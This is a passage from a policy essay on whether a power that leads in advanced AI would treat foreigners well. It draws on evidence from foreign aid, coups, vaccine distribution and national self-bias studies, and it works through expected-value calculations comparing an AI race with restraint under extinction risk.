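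The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush launched in 2003, is better evidence of concern for foreigners, because most of the people it helped live in African countries that can do little for the United States in return. Gaumer, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief*, compared changes in death rates in 90 countries that received the money with changes in 67 that received little or none. They estimate that PEPFAR reduced deaths from all causes by 10 to 21 percent between 2004 and 2018. The reduction was 17 to 27 percent in the 30 countries that received the most per person, as one would expect if the programme was responsible. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether PEPFAR reduced adult deaths, and a replication, *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality*,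 cautiously concluded that it did.

The usual estimate is that PEPFAR has saved about 26 million lives. Crown, Stenoien and colleagues (2026), in *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries*, put the figure at 84.6 million in 30 countries by counting the entire fall in deaths relative to a comparison group. That seems too high, because it implies more than 7 million lives saved in 2022 alone, over three times the number of people AIDS killed worldwide in its worst year. The comparison countries also had much lower birth rates, so their populations were probably ageing faster, which would have raised their death rates regardless of PEPFAR.

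Even 26 million lives reveal less about w than one might expect. Crown and colleagues put American investment in PEPFAR at over $120 billion, or about $4,600 for each life saved. American regulators value preventing a death at home at more than $13 million. A government that used that figure consistently would fund PEPFAR even if it counted a foreigner's life at about 1/2,800 of an American's. The true weight could be far higher, because generosity sets only a minimum, but saving lives in poor countries is so cheap that even a great humanitarian achievement sets a very low one. (The $13 million figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks, and many domestic programmes spend less per life, so the ratio is rough.)

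The United States has also tried to overthrow foreign governments. In *Covert Regime Change*, Lindsey O'Rourke used government archives and presidential libraries to count 64 covert attempts during the Cold War, about ten times the number of overt ones. The covert attempts included sponsoring coups, aiding dissidents and trying to assassinate leaders. In 1954, the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president, and the civil war that began six years later killed about 200,000 people.

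Some of these operations were what O'Rourke calls preventive, meaning they aimed to stop a country from doing something that might make it a future threat, such as joining a rival alliance. Others were hegemonic, meaning they aimed to keep the target government subordinate to the United States. Most of the operations eventually became public, and many had consequences that their planners didn't foresee. Scholars reviewing the book in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-3* (2021) remarked on how often the United States chose such methods despite its professed commitment to liberal norms.

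Secrecy also weakens the claim that elections protect foreigners, since American voters couldn't punish an operation they didn't know about. PEPFAR has probably saved many more people than the coups killed, but the coups are the closer precedent for AI because they show what the United States did when foreign governments used their independence in ways it disliked.

### China's record abroad and at home

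AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary, counted $1.34 trillion in Chinese loans and grants to low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2021. Most of this was lending, often at close to commercial rates. Researchers who obtained 100 of the contracts found widespread confidentiality clauses, as well as terms that let Chinese lenders cancel a loan if the borrower changed its policies in ways that hurt Chinese interests. China has charged about 5 percent interest on emergency loans to countries in distress, compared with about 2 percent for loans from the International Monetary Fund.

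Some American officials have called Chinese lending "debt-trap diplomacy", usually citing the Sri Lankan port of Hambantota, which a Chinese company leased for 99 years in 2017. The charge is exaggerated. Sri Lanka owed most of its foreign debt to other lenders and used the lease money to build up its reserves. Many borrowers also got roads and power stations that nobody else would finance. But a lender can do its borrowers a lot of good without caring about them, so the loans don't show that China's w is above 0.

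Since 1949, China has sent armies into Tibet, Korea, India and Vietnam. Its month-long invasion of Vietnam in 1979, which Deng Xiaoping described as teaching a lesson, killed tens of thousands of people. China hasn't fought a major war since, while the United States has invaded Iraq and Afghanistan, among other countries. But Chinese ships have killed Vietnamese sailors in a clash over a reef and fired water cannon at Filipino boats, and Beijing rejects a 2016 tribunal ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. For more than four decades, foreigners have had less to fear from Chinese armies than from American ones, but smaller countries within easy reach of China's navy have some reason to worry.

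China's treatment of its own minorities is a separate kind of evidence. It has held perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang, and in 2022 the UN human rights office found that its conduct there might amount to crimes against humanity. This is weak evidence of how China treats Kenyans while Kenya governs itself, but much stronger evidence of how it treats people it fully controls and suspects of disloyalty. Kenyans might join that group under unipolar Chinese control. The comparable American evidence, such as the dispossession of Native Americans and racial segregation in the South, is mostly older, which counts in America's favour if recent conduct is the better guide.

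### Who got the COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 pandemic tested many countries at once, because they all wanted vaccines and couldn't make them fast enough. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates from officially reported deaths that vaccines prevented about 14.4 million deaths in their first year. But the world missed its targets for supplying poorer countries. By the end of 2021, vaccination coverage was about 75 percent in high-income countries and under 2 percent in many low-income ones.

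Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, modeled how COVID-19 deaths in 152 countries would have changed if the same vaccine doses had been shared among countries in proportion to population. About 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39 percent in low-income countries and risen by 22 percent in high-income ones. If doses had gone to the oldest people first, wherever they lived, the fall would have been 30 percent and the rise 16 percent.

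So if rich countries had shared vaccines, more of their own people would have died unless they had kept their restrictions longer. Moore and colleagues estimate that sharing combined with longer restrictions would have lowered the worldwide death rate by about 37 percent, partly because fewer infections would have given the virus fewer chances to evolve. They acknowledge that behaviour is very hard to predict, and their model ignores vaccine refusal and the difficulty of delivering doses. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* modelled twenty poorer countries and estimated that vaccinating at rich countries' speed would have prevented more than half of their deaths, but this would have required more doses. Getting the doses they did receive as early as rich countries got theirs would have prevented between 6 and 50 percent.

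A government that gives its citizens moderate priority could have vaccinated its own elderly against COVID-19 first and then shared doses. In Moore and colleagues' model, sharing once everyone over 65 had been offered two doses brought large gains. Waiting until everyone over 40 had been offered two doses brought much smaller gains, because many people in poor countries had caught the virus by then. Rich countries mostly kept doses for themselves longer than in either scenario, vaccinating young adults and starting on boosters while health workers in Africa waited for vaccines.

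During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly put national self-interest ahead of global welfare when distributing vaccines. The two conflicted, despite politicians' frequent claim that nobody was safe until everyone was safe. In *Optimal COVID-19 Vaccine Sharing Between Two Nations*, a model of two countries with heavy travel between them, the country that made the vaccine minimised its own deaths by restricting travel and keeping every dose until it had vaccinated its whole population. India, a major producer, curbed exports when its own epidemic surged in 2021. China exported more than a billion doses but sold most of them. The United States later donated hundreds of millions, largely after Americans who wanted a vaccine had been able to get one.

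### How quickly American aid changed

On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration suspended most American foreign aid. Seven weeks later, it announced it was cancelling 83 percent of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which it then dissolved. The agency had operated under eleven presidents and had been the world's largest humanitarian donor. Yet in 2023, before these cuts, the United States gave only 0.24 percent of its national income in aid, ranking 25th among 30 donor countries.

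Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025) made the best-known estimate of the consequences in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*. They compared death rates in 133 countries and territories that received different amounts of USAID money, adjusting for income, sanitation, health care and other factors. High funding was associated with a 15 percent lower death rate, from which they calculated that USAID prevented 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. They then projected 14.1 million additional deaths by 2030 if the 83 percent cut in 2025 led to no funding from 2026.

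Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) contains a strong criticism of these numbers. If death rates at each age had stayed at their 2001 levels, about 160 million more people would have died over the period, so the study's estimate attributes 58 percent of the world's progress to one agency. The same research group later estimated that all foreign aid lowered death rates by 23 percent, and USAID provided only about a sixth of that aid. Cavalcanti and colleagues themselves caution that unmeasured differences between countries could explain some of the association.

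The Center for Global Development estimated the number of lives lost by dividing the fall in American aid spending by the average cost of saving a life, which it put at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian and food aid. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance* instead uses models of particular diseases and assumes that nobody replaces the lost funding.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Additional deaths |
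|---|---|---|
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | USAID funding falls by 83% in 2025, then ends | 14.1 million by 2030 (range 8.5–19.7 million) |
| *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance* | All American health aid ends and nobody replaces it | 4.1 million from AIDS by 2030, plus deaths from tuberculosis and among children |
| Center for Global Development | American spending falls as budget records show | 0.5–1 million in 2025 |

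Sriram (2026) explains in *Financing the transition* that these figures measure different things, so they can't be added together or treated as competing estimates of the same thing. Even the size of the cut is uncertain. Sriram reports that American health aid fell by 67 percent in 2025, while the Center for Global Development found that new commitments for global health fell by 33 percent from the year before. The Center's researchers describe any estimate of lives lost as guesswork without better data from the ground. They add that their own figures may be too high, because the administration gave some priority to lifesaving programmes and other donors or national governments may fill some of the gaps. Reason's critic accepts the lower estimates as serious work.

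Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Elon Musk, who led the cuts to USAID, have both said that no deaths resulted. Daniel, Augustine and colleagues interviewed parents who believe that losing American-funded care contributed to their children's deaths (*Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts*, 2026). Associated Press reporters have linked further deaths in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia to the cuts, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026). PEPFAR survived, but a survey of 166 organisations that it funded found that cancelled awards had closed more than 1,700 clinics and other sites (Ungar, *US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV*, 2026). Only about a quarter of the organisations contacted replied, and they may not be typical.

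If saving a foreigner's life costs $3,457 and regulators value an American's at $13 million, a government that understood the consequences and still cut the aid would be valuing a foreigner's life at less than about 1/3,800 of an American's. If saving a life costs three times as much, the fraction would be about 1/1,250. Neither estimate applies to officials who sincerely believed the aid was useless, although they could have checked before stopping it.

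The new American strategy makes aid more openly an exchange, in which the United States increasingly pays foreign governments directly in return for concessions such as access to health data. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium also announced aid cuts of between 25 and 40 percent, so countries that lost American aid could not rely on other rich democracies to replace it. Nigeria's health minister said that responsibility for Nigerians' care "ultimately rests on us", and its parliament found $200 million for health, but American health aid to the country may have fallen by about $500 million.

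### Would a power with advanced AI behave the same way?

Past empires depended on the foreigners they controlled. The Dutch relied on Javanese villagers to grow cane, Britain on Indian soldiers and taxpayers, and the Soviet Union on Polish and Czech factories. This dependence led to forced labour and heavy taxes, but it also gave rulers a reason to keep their subjects alive and fairly productive. A country whose AI systems and robots did nearly all its work would have less reason either to exploit foreigners or to look after them.

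Some of the worst treatment of foreigners in history came from rulers who wanted land but not the people on it. The Dzungars and many indigenous peoples of Australia and North America fared worse than the Javanese, partly because the powers that displaced them did not need them. AI might remove the motive for taking land as well if output came to depend mostly on machines, although machines would still need energy, minerals and space, which foreigners have in abundance.

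Rivalry between powers has both helped and harmed foreigners. It gave the United States a reason to rebuild Western Europe, and American aid fell from over half a percent of national income in the early 1960s to 0.10 percent in 1998, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. But PEPFAR began when the United States had no equal, and it is the best single piece of evidence that a dominant power can be generous without a rival to compete with. Rivalry also led to many coups. A power without rivals would no longer need to stop countries from joining an opposing alliance, so O'Rourke's preventive motive would largely disappear. The hegemonic motive would remain, and a government with AI surveillance and persuasion could act on it with fewer resources and less risk of discovery.

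Morals have changed since Lytton's day, as a defender of a benevolent lead may point out. Few governments now claim a right to rule others by conquest, and voters in rich countries have supported foreign aid for decades. Recent evidence should therefore count for more than Victorian evidence. But the vaccine shortage and the end of USAID are among the most recent cases on the list, and both involved democracies.

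Abundance is the best reason to expect dominant powers to treat foreigners better, since a rich enough power could end poverty even if it were only slightly generous. Rich countries did donate more vaccines once they had plenty, but the 2025 cuts ended help that was already very cheap. In the earlier example, where one country earns nearly all of a vastly larger world income, its government would refuse to end poverty abroad only if it valued each citizen more than about 1,400 times as much as a foreigner. Taken literally, a weight on foreigners below 1/3,800 implies that it would refuse, while PEPFAR's minimum of 1/2,800 is consistent with either outcome. These ratios are too rough to predict a refusal, but they make it unsafe to assume that abundance would guarantee generosity.

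The record supports a weight w above 0 for at least some powers some of the time, and one that can change within a few years under the same constitution. It also suggests that America has sometimes been much more generous than its rivals, but not that it would remain so. A small weight may be enough when foreigners need something the power can provide very easily, such as medicine in a very rich world. It protects them far less when they want something the power doesn't want to give up. Guatemala in 1954 and Hungary in 1956 needed only to be left alone, but the United States intervened in Guatemala and the Soviet Union in Hungary.

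## Why states overrate their own benevolence

A government deciding whether to seek dominance has to estimate how well it would treat foreigners once it won. Past dominant powers have a mixed record, but officials may give more weight to their own view of their country's intentions, which is probably too favourable. People reason towards flattering conclusions and remember their own country's part in history best. They also get most of their news at home, from leaders and companies that benefit from describing their lead as good for the world.

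### Why moral self-praise is easy

The clearest evidence that people overrate their own goodness concerns individuals, not nations. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked people online to rate, from 1 to 7, how well 30 traits described themselves and the average person. For "honest", the mean rating was 5.93 for themselves and 4.44 for the average person. For "trustworthy", it was 6.10 and 4.30. They rated themselves as less sociable than the average person, at 4.31 against 4.99.

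Part of the moral gap is reasonable. People know more about themselves than about strangers, so a careful guess about a stranger's honesty should be closer to the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated the size of this reasonable part from how closely people's self-ratings resembled everyone else's. The remainder was larger for morality than for competence or sociability, and virtually all of the 270 people in the main analysis showed it. One likely reason is that moral traits are desirable, hard to check and open to interpretation.

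A state's benevolence is at least as hard to check as a person's, since its citizens rarely meet the foreigners it affects. It is also open to interpretation, because a government can count the aid it gives while overlooking the trade it blocks. But Tappin and McKay didn't study nations, and in Medical Xpress' *Who is the fairest of them all?* (2016) they said their laboratory was still investigating how the illusion appears in groups.

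People seem able to think well of their country even when they think badly of their fellow citizens. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, found that 53 percent of American adults thought Americans had bad morals. According to Deseret News (2026), the United States was the only one of 25 countries where more people said "bad" than "good", while about nine in ten said "good" in Sweden, India, Indonesia and Canada. Yet in YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2026), 58 percent of American citizens rated their country better than average, including 26 percent who called it the greatest in the world.

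### A country's place in its own memory

For *We Made History*, Zaromb and colleagues (2018) asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what share of world history their own country had contributed, from 0 to 100 percent. The average answer was 11 percent in Switzerland, 30 in the United States, 39 in Malaysia and 61 in Russia. The 35 national averages added up to 1,156 percent, although the shares of all the world's countries can't total more than 100. If those 35 countries had contributed all of history equally, each one's share would be less than 3 percent.

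Memory, as well as vanity, may explain why people overrate their own country. When students think about world history, they mostly recall their own country's history, which they know best, and so conclude that their country must matter a great deal. Adults do something similar. Washington University in St. Louis' *National narcissism rears its head in study of WWII* reports that people in both the former Allied and the former Axis countries overestimated their own country's importance to the war effort.

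These studies measure importance, and an important country can do enormous harm. But the same habit of memory could easily distort judgements of benevolence. An American who spent a week at school on the Marshall Plan and ten minutes on the coup in Guatemala will more easily recall times when her country helped than times when it did harm.

Psychologists use the term "national narcissism" for the belief that one's nation is exceptional and that others fail to appreciate it. *A Small Price to Pay* (Gronfeldt, Cislak and colleagues, 2022) measured it partly by asking British people whether the world "would be a much better place" if Britain had a major say in it, a claim close to the argument for backing a benevolent power. Most of the 298 participants disagreed with such statements, averaging 2.37 out of 7. They came from Facebook groups and leaned left, so Britain as a whole might score higher.

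Gronfeldt and colleagues had participants read about the British government's decision, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, not to join a European Union scheme for buying ventilators. The more nationally narcissistic participants were, the more they agreed that staying out would have been right even if it hurt British people. Ordinary attachment to Britain made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for narcissism. In another of their studies, nationally narcissistic Americans were more willing to release an untested COVID-19 vaccine in order to beat other countries. Releasing an untested AI system for the same reason would be a similar choice, but these findings are correlations among members of the public, and the researchers did not study officials.

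### What citizens hear

Even fair-minded citizens can judge their country only by the information that reaches them. China's government censors the news, and Chinese respondents were the most positive about their country's direction in the 2026 Democracy Perception Index, an international survey by the polling firm Nira Data. The Living Library reports that pessimism was especially pronounced in democracies. Democracy Without Borders cautions that where governments restrict the media, favourable answers may reflect what the state lets people hear.

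Even with a free press, Americans divide by party in how they judge their country. In 2023, when Joe Biden was president, 72 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said the United States contributed to peace and stability in the world. By March 2026, under Trump, the share had fallen to 35 percent among Democrats and risen to 82 percent among Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Now Say U.S. Foreign Policy Ignores the Interests* (2026). The change in American policy between the two surveys can't by itself explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. A government's supporters seem to judge its conduct abroad most generously, and most of the officials who would decide how to use a lead in AI are its supporters.

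The public is also poorly informed about the race itself. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Yet American companies have the strongest public models. People who believe their country is behind may be more willing to see a bid for dominance as self-defence.

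### Who gains from the claim

Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation could make America lose its lead in AI, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. This argument is much more attractive if the lead benefits the world and not just American companies. An AI company that persuades officials that America's lead benefits the world may get lighter rules and larger government contracts. A Chinese official has similar reasons to tell Beijing that foreigners will welcome Chinese AI.

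This can happen without anyone lying. An executive who doubts that her company's victory would be good for the world is less likely to want the top job or keep it, so the people who speak for the company will tend to sincerely believe that it would be. There is little direct research on how strong this effect is. An incentive to make a claim doesn't make it false, but we should expect to hear this one whether or not it is true. Voters, at least, seem able to resist it. When Change Research put the choice to them directly, they consistently preferred rules, even at the risk of losing the lead.

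### Hearing the same plan from a rival

People who overrate their own side may also underrate what the other side offers. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Participants liked it less when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan when told it came from the other side.

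Some suspicion of a rival's offer makes sense, because the rival presumably expects to gain from it and may read vague terms in its own favour. But someone who rates every offer lower because it comes from a rival will miss agreements that benefit both sides. The effect varied with people's politics in the second study, where Arabs and Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish "doves" did not.

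Unlike Tappin and McKay's study, this one concerns national rivals. It suggests that Washington might praise a plan for inspecting AI laboratories if the plan were American but reject the same plan if it were Chinese, and that Beijing might do the reverse. If each government also overrates its own good intentions, it will take the other's refusal as proof of bad faith.

### How the two powers look from elsewhere

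The opinions of people in other countries are a check on a state's view of itself. Between February and May 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries and territories outside the United States, and asked Americans some of the same questions (*Comparing how Americans and others around the world view the United States*, 2026).

| Belief about the United States | All Americans | Republicans | Democrats | Median elsewhere |
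|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contributes to world peace and stability | 57% | 82% | 35% | 35% |
| It takes other countries' interests into account | 46% | 70% | 24% | 32% |
| Its government respects its people's freedoms | 57% | 79% | 38% | 39% |

Americans think better of their country than most outsiders do, but Republicans account for the whole gap. Democrats now judge it much as foreigners do, or a little more harshly. This probably reflects their opinion of Trump more than any immunity to bias, since they were twice as likely to credit America with promoting peace when Biden was president. Americans can also be frank about their country. In the same survey, 83 percent said that it interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with a median of 75 percent in 17 middle-income countries.

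China has overtaken the United States in international popularity. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver et al., 2026) reports that in 20 countries surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 percent, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 32 to 46 percent. China is now ahead in 25 of the 36 places surveyed and the United States in six. *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (Axios, 2026) describes China's lead as a first in some 20 years of Pew's polling. Kenyans view both countries favourably, China (76 percent) somewhat more than the United States (63 percent).

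The Democracy Perception Index also puts China ahead of the United States, but it shows a different trend. The index scores countries from −100 to +100. In 2026, the United States scored −16, Russia −11 and China +7, based on 46,600 people in 85 countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump* (2026). A year earlier, ScienceBlog (2025) reported −5 for the United States and +14 for China. China's score on this index fell while opinion of China rose in Pew's countries. Both surveys show a sharp decline in opinion of the United States, which is safer to rely on than any claim that global opinion of China is improving.

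People apparently tend to trust their own government to regulate AI more than they trust the United States or China. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 37 percent of people in 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 percent for China and 53 percent for the European Union. Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* found that a median of 55 percent trusted their own country, with national figures ranging from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India.

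### What outsiders miss

Outsiders can be biased or badly informed too. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) found that 65 percent of people in Kenya approved of Trump's handling of international humanitarian aid, the year after his administration cancelled most of USAID's programmes. Pew did not ask whether respondents knew about the cuts. In Nigeria, 82 percent of Christians viewed the United States favourably, compared with 36 percent of Muslims.

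Foreigners' opinions of a country also increasingly follow their opinion of its leader. Schulman (2026), in *International views of the U.S. and its president are increasingly correlated*, found that the median correlation between the two rose from 0.34 in 2024 to 0.55 in 2026. Among South Koreans with no confidence in Trump, 71 percent liked the United States in 2017, but 68 percent disliked it in 2026. Opinions of China and Xi have moved closer together as well. Polls about a country are therefore much better evidence of how people feel about its current leader than of how the state would use decisive power over fifty years.

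People who live near a power may have better evidence of how benevolent it is than people far away. Canadians and Mexicans like China better than the United States, while Indians, Japanese, Filipinos and South Koreans like the United States better than China. Perhaps each power looks kinder from a distance, though there are large exceptions, such as Pakistan, which borders China and strongly prefers it to the United States.

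### How far to believe a state about itself

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to correct for bias. Suppose there are two rival states, and at first each seems equally likely to be the more benevolent. Citizens call their own state the more benevolent one 90 percent of the time when this is true and 70 percent of the time when it is false. After hearing them say so, the chance that they are right is

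(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

Their praise raises the probability by only about six percentage points because they would probably have given it anyway. These rates are invented, and the next table shows how much the result depends on them.

| Citizens say it when true | Citizens say it when false | Chance it is true, once they have said it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 82% |
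| 90% | 70% | 56% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 95% | 39% |

In the last row, a state's self-praise is evidence against its benevolence. That could happen if better states let their citizens complain and worse states punished complaints. The pessimism of respondents from democracies in the Democracy Perception Index is some evidence that this happens.

If the rival's citizens make the same claim about their own state, even the six points disappear. With rates of 90 and 70 percent, the chance of hearing both claims is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, whichever state is more benevolent. Hearing both therefore leaves the probability at 50 percent.

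Asking more citizens helps only if they judge independently. Ten independent Americans who all praised America would raise the probability from 50 to about 92 percent. But if those ten went to similar schools and follow the same news, their agreement provides an amount of evidence closer to one independent judgment than to ten.

Criticism from citizens would be much more informative than praise. With the same rates, if citizens declined to call their state the more benevolent, the probability that it is would fall from 50 to 25 percent. Foreigners can be useful witnesses even when they are often wrong. Suppose they call a state the more benevolent 60 percent of the time when it is and 30 percent of the time when it isn't. Their favorable verdict alone would raise the probability from 50 to 67 percent, a bigger change than citizens' praise produces.

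An official can apply the same correction to her own confidence. Suppose she feels sure that her country would govern the world well, and that people in her position feel sure 90 percent of the time when they are right and 70 percent of the time when they are wrong. If she starts from even odds, feeling sure raises the probability that she is right to only 56 percent. In the earlier example, dominance was better than shared control only if that probability was above 62.5 percent, so she should not seek dominance just because she feels sure.

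### Swapping the names

A simpler check, which needs no numbers, is to ask whether the argument would convince us if a rival's citizens made it. An American official and a Chinese official could both sincerely say, "We have no wish to rule anyone, our values are good for all people, and our rival would abuse this power, so we must get it first." An American who would not accept this argument for Chinese dominance can't expect a Kenyan to accept it for American dominance.

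Psychologists have already made a swap of this kind, though for another purpose. *We're All the Same*, a study of French people's attitudes to Russia's attack on Ukraine, used the statement about Britain having a major say in the world but replaced Britain with France. The statement sounds equally natural about either country, which suggests that its appeal comes mostly from national feeling.

Other arguments stop being true when the countries' names are swapped. An American can say that her country's courts rule against the president and that its voters can remove him, which isn't true of China. A Chinese citizen can say that his country has not fought a major war since 1979, which isn't true of the United States. Each should admit that the other's fact would count in favour of their own country if it were true there. Swapping the names removes the appeals to good intentions and leaves facts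 that someone from a third country, such as Kenya, can weigh, though it doesn't decide between the two.

The test can also lead people to reject a good argument. Maoz and colleagues' participants disliked a plan partly because of who had supposedly written it, and an American may dismiss a sound case for the same reason when a Chinese official makes it. It would be fairer to give the argument to people in third countries, telling half of them that it came from Washington and half that it came from Beijing. If the argument contained no facts specific to either country, any difference between the two groups' verdicts would measure the effect of the supposed source.

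### When the biased judge is right

A mother who thinks her daughter is the fastest swimmer in the school is biased, but she may be right, since one of the girls is the fastest. Her bias is a reason to time the girls, but it isn't evidence that her daughter is slow.

Outsiders can measure some differences between states in a similar way. *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) explains that the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate hundreds of features of democracy around the world. Those ratings cover how states govern at home, so they can't establish how a state would treat Kenyans. But outsiders can also count aid payments and war deaths, check whether a government obeys international rulings, and see whether it lets foreign inspectors test its AI systems.

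Ordinary people abroad can also separate their overall opinion of a country from their view of how its government treats its people. Although most of the countries in Pew's survey preferred China overall, a median of 39 percent of people said the American government respected its people's freedoms, compared with 26 percent for the Chinese government.

People who fear bias can end up refusing to compare states at all. In 1940, both Britain and Germany claimed to be defending civilisation, and the British overrated the benevolence of their empire. But it would have been a terrible mistake for a Dutch citizen to conclude that the two claims cancelled out and that it made no difference which country won. She could have ignored both claims and looked at how the German army was treating Poland.

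## Weighing extinction risk against the leader's values

Suppose a Kenyan has discounted both powers' praise of themselves and concluded that one would govern the world better. She still has to ask how much danger is worth accepting to help it win. If a race makes it more likely that an uncontrolled AI kills everyone, there may be no one left to benefit from that power's rule.

### Survival times value

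Longtermists have a formula for this comparison. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) starts from the two things that can happen this century. Humanity may get through it, or it may suffer a catastrophe that leaves the future worth almost nothing. The second possibility adds almost nothing to the total, so

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance that we survive the century, and F is the expected value of the future if we do. The future's value is 0 if all life from Earth has died out and 1 if it is the "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. Failing to survive includes extinction, but also an AI takeover that leaves a nearly worthless future, even if some people live through it.

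In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates the formula with an 80 percent chance of survival and a future worth 10 percent of the best one. Removing all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making the future perfect would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would add as much as removing all the risk.

The 0.72 measures the distance to a perfect future, which neither Washington nor Beijing offers, so it doesn't show that the leader's values matter far more than the danger of extinction. A race between the two powers can raise F only by the difference in value between an American-led and a Chinese-led future, multiplied by the change in the better power's chance of leading. Forethought similarly concedes that if the case for working on F fails, it is probably because F is hard to change.

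### How much a race has to achieve

Suppose that restraint leaves a 10 percent risk of extinction and racing makes it 15 percent. Under restraint, two powers are equally likely to lead. The future would be worth 0.75 under one and 0.45 under the other, an average of 0.60. Let x be the amount by which racing raises the better power's chance of leading. Then

Restraint: 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54  
Racing: 0.85 × (0.60 + 0.30x)

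Racing is better only if 0.60 + 0.30x exceeds about 0.635, so x must exceed about 0.12. This means the race must raise the better power's chance from 50 percent to at least about 62 percent.

Now suppose the two futures are worth 0.625 and 0.575, a gap of only 0.05. To offset its harm, the race would have to raise the better power's chance of winning by 71 percentage points. That chance starts at 50 percent and can rise by only 50 points, so even a race the better power was certain to win would do more harm than good.

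In general, racing pays only if

x > (added risk of extinction / chance of surviving a race) × (average value / gap in value)

| Extinction risk if they race (10% under restraint) | Points needed if the gap is 0.30 | If the gap is 0.10 | If the gap is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| 15% | 12 | 35 | 71 (impossible) |
| 20% | 25 | 75 (impossible) | 150 (impossible) |

The gap between the two values matters only relative to their average. If the better power's future were worth 0.10 and the other's 0.05, the gap would again be 0.05, but one future would be twice as good as the other and the race would need to add only 9 points. MacAskill's belief that we will probably miss most of what is possible doesn't by itself favour racing, because dividing both values by ten doesn't change the threshold.

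The calculation can also support taking very large risks. With values of 0.75 and 0.45, a race that made the better power certain to lead would be worth running at any extinction risk below 28 percent.

Two assumptions help the case for racing here. One is that restraint ends with a single leader. If restraint instead led to shared control worth 0.70, the race would have to add 47 points. The other is that the rival doesn't match the better power's effort. If the rival speeds up in response, x may end up close to zero while the added danger remains.

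### Attempts to fill in the inputs

One attempt to estimate these quantities is a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and averages the results. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as an argument between two friends about a pause. Its scale differs from MacAskill's, since 1 is the average value of a future in which an international consortium builds transformative AI without time pressure and avoids disaster.

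| Who builds transformative AI | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it goes safely | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| America, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, with America not racing | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Racing scored 0.754 on average, slightly higher than the 0.722 for leaving the field to China, which surprised the author. America could do better than racing by campaigning for the consortium, if the campaign was likely enough to succeed. Campaigning scored 0.748 with a 10 percent chance of success, just below racing, and 0.774 with a 20 percent chance. The author took 20 percent as the point where campaigning becomes the better choice, but didn't test any chances between 10 and 20 percent. The break-even chance is actually about 12 or 13 percent.

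Racing wins narrowly, and the result depends on guesses that could easily change. If the extinction risk from China without a race were 11 percent instead of 15, leaving AI development to China would score higher. On the other hand, the results imply that America wins only about 53 percent of the simulated races, because the model draws the two countries' dates independently and the random variation mostly swamps a one-year lead. A more secure American lead would strengthen the case for racing.

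The author's own estimate of the risk was near 55 percent, far above the 10 percent in the table. If the odds of catastrophe rise by the same factor in all four rows, racing still scores higher than ceding to China, by about 0.33 to 0.29, because America is still assumed to be the safer builder. But the campaign for a consortium would then need only about a 7 percent chance of success to be worth trying, so greater danger strengthens the case for seeking an agreement even when success is unlikely.

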